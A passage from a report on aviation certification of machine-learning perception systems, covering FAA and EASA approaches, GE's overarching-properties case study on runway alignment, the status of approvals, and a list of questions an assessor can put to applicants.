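The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours using existing methods wherever they work and introducing AI gradually, starting with less critical functions. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. Initial approvals will cover only learned AI.

In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained network that applicants should write requirements and provide evidence for. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them, and the right-hand column shows how each applies to the taxiing aircraft.

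| Characteristic | Example of evidence |
|---|---|
| Precision: agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Miss rate on the collected images |
| Behaviour inside and outside the ODD | Alerts for suitcases; response to a picture of the hangar wall |
| Expected error in prediction | Estimated miss rate in new encounters |
| Level of confidence | 95% confidence that no more than 2 in 10,000 encounters end in a miss |
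| Sensitivity to changes in the input | Effect of a slightly darker image |
| Data completeness | Images for all valid combinations of conditions |

A weakness of the FAA's definition of behaviour is that it calls the network's output "intended" for inputs inside the ODD and "unintended" only for inputs outside it. The network that learnt to look for white tape fails on ordinary suitcases, which are well inside the ODD. The FAA's terms count this failure as part of the expected error, where it will appear only if the test images include suitcases without tape.

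The FAA also sponsors research on assurance methods. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviews current verification methods and in-flight monitors that limit a network's effects. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and concludes that assurance methods must improve significantly before networks can be used safely in critical systems.

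### Overarching Properties

DO-178C's objectives prescribe particular kinds of evidence. The FAA and NASA are considering an alternative in which the applicant argues that a product has three properties, and chooses the evidence to suit:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what its definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
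- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Paul and colleagues, engineers at GE, tried this approach on a hypothetical Level A system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. Under the proposed scheme, engineers would apply the three properties to the networks and could keep DO-178C for the conventional software. The report is research and does not represent FAA policy.

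Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can point to the unneeded parts of a network. Paul and colleagues instead ask engineers to list every way the network component could fail dangerously, and to have a requirement that addresses each failure, either on the component or on the equipment that uses its output. For the tape detector, the list would include "fails to report an obstacle" even if nobody knew about the tape. The developers would then need something else, such as a radar, to catch the missed obstacle.

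The approach therefore depends on a good list and effective safeguards. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can hardly prove that such a list is complete. Their example safeguard signals a failure when the three networks' results all differ from one another for 10 consecutive cycles. If all three networks make the same mistake, their results agree and the safeguard does not detect it.

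One of their sample requirements is that the network "shall compute the angle" between the aircraft and the runway centre line, but the requirement gives no permitted error. The network they use has a combined squared error of 15.7 on night images and between 2.7 and 3.7 in other light. A tester could run all 26,396 test images and still be unable to tell whether the night result passes. Applying the intent argument should reveal this omission, since it calls for verifiable requirements, but its structure doesn't supply the missing limit.

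### Where the two authorities differ

Bezzecchi and colleagues find that the FAA and EASA agree more on the problems than on the order in which to solve them. Both accept that existing standards leave gaps for machine learning, and both begin with frozen networks in less critical functions. EASA wants general guidance in place first, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications and standardise later.

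EASA and the FAA also have different concerns about ED-324. EASA worries that it may arrive too late for the European rules, while the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network. The FAA's concern matters for testing because good records of the data and training help an assessor understand a failure, but only tests of the installed network can measure its miss rate. An applicant seeking approval from both authorities will probably need both the records and the tests.

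Without a common approach, companies may have to produce evidence twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest joint pilot projects and more use of the authorities' existing agreement to accept each other's findings. In June, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the agencies' leaders would regularly review progress on certification routes and flight-deck automation.

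### Approvals so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of either authority approving a learned perception function for use in a certified aircraft. Collins's issue paper is the clearest precedent, but it covers a Level D function that works from numerical inputs.

The forecast dates for a first approval have moved later. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected approval of PilotEye, a neural-network object detection system it was developing with Avidyne, by early 2025. At that year's Paris Airshow, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with both authorities. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to formally approve its first AI systems by the end of 2025.

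A company can agree on a method and still be years from approval. An applicant who cites one of these projects as a precedent should therefore be able to produce the approval, including its level and conditions.

### Questions for an assessor

Britain's Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) advises developers to explain carefully how hazard analysis, performance requirements, data requirements and learning methods together show that a system does what its users need. An assessor who reads "100% requirement coverage" in an application can test that explanation with these questions:

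1. Who looked for missing requirements, and what did they find? A pilot and an airport driver should have seen the list of conditions.
2. How many of the covered requirements concern the network's performance? The figure should not mix them with requirements for data or documents.
3. Could a test fail each requirement? "Detect obstacles" and "compute the angle" need numbers first.
4. Does "full coverage" mean one test per requirement, every condition, every pair or every combination? Ask for the empty combinations and the reason for each exclusion.
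5. Is the permitted miss rate per image or per encounter, and which part of the safety assessment does it come from?
6. How many independent encounters did the testers run, and did they fix that number and the permitted misses in advance?
7. What was the worst result for any condition or pair of conditions, and how often does that situation occur in service?
8. Which results come from simulated or generated images? The applicant should have compared some of them with staged approaches.
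9. How many versions of the network failed before this one, and did the last test use new encounters?
10. Did the final tests use the aircraft's own camera and computer, with the final pre-processing and post-processing?
11. How did the developers look for behaviour that no requirement describes? They should be able to name inputs they tried outside the requirements, and what happened.
12. When the network misses an obstacle, what else prevents the collision, and would glare or mist disable that too?
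13. Who will notice if the aircraft starts flying to airports unlike those in the tests, and what will they do about it?
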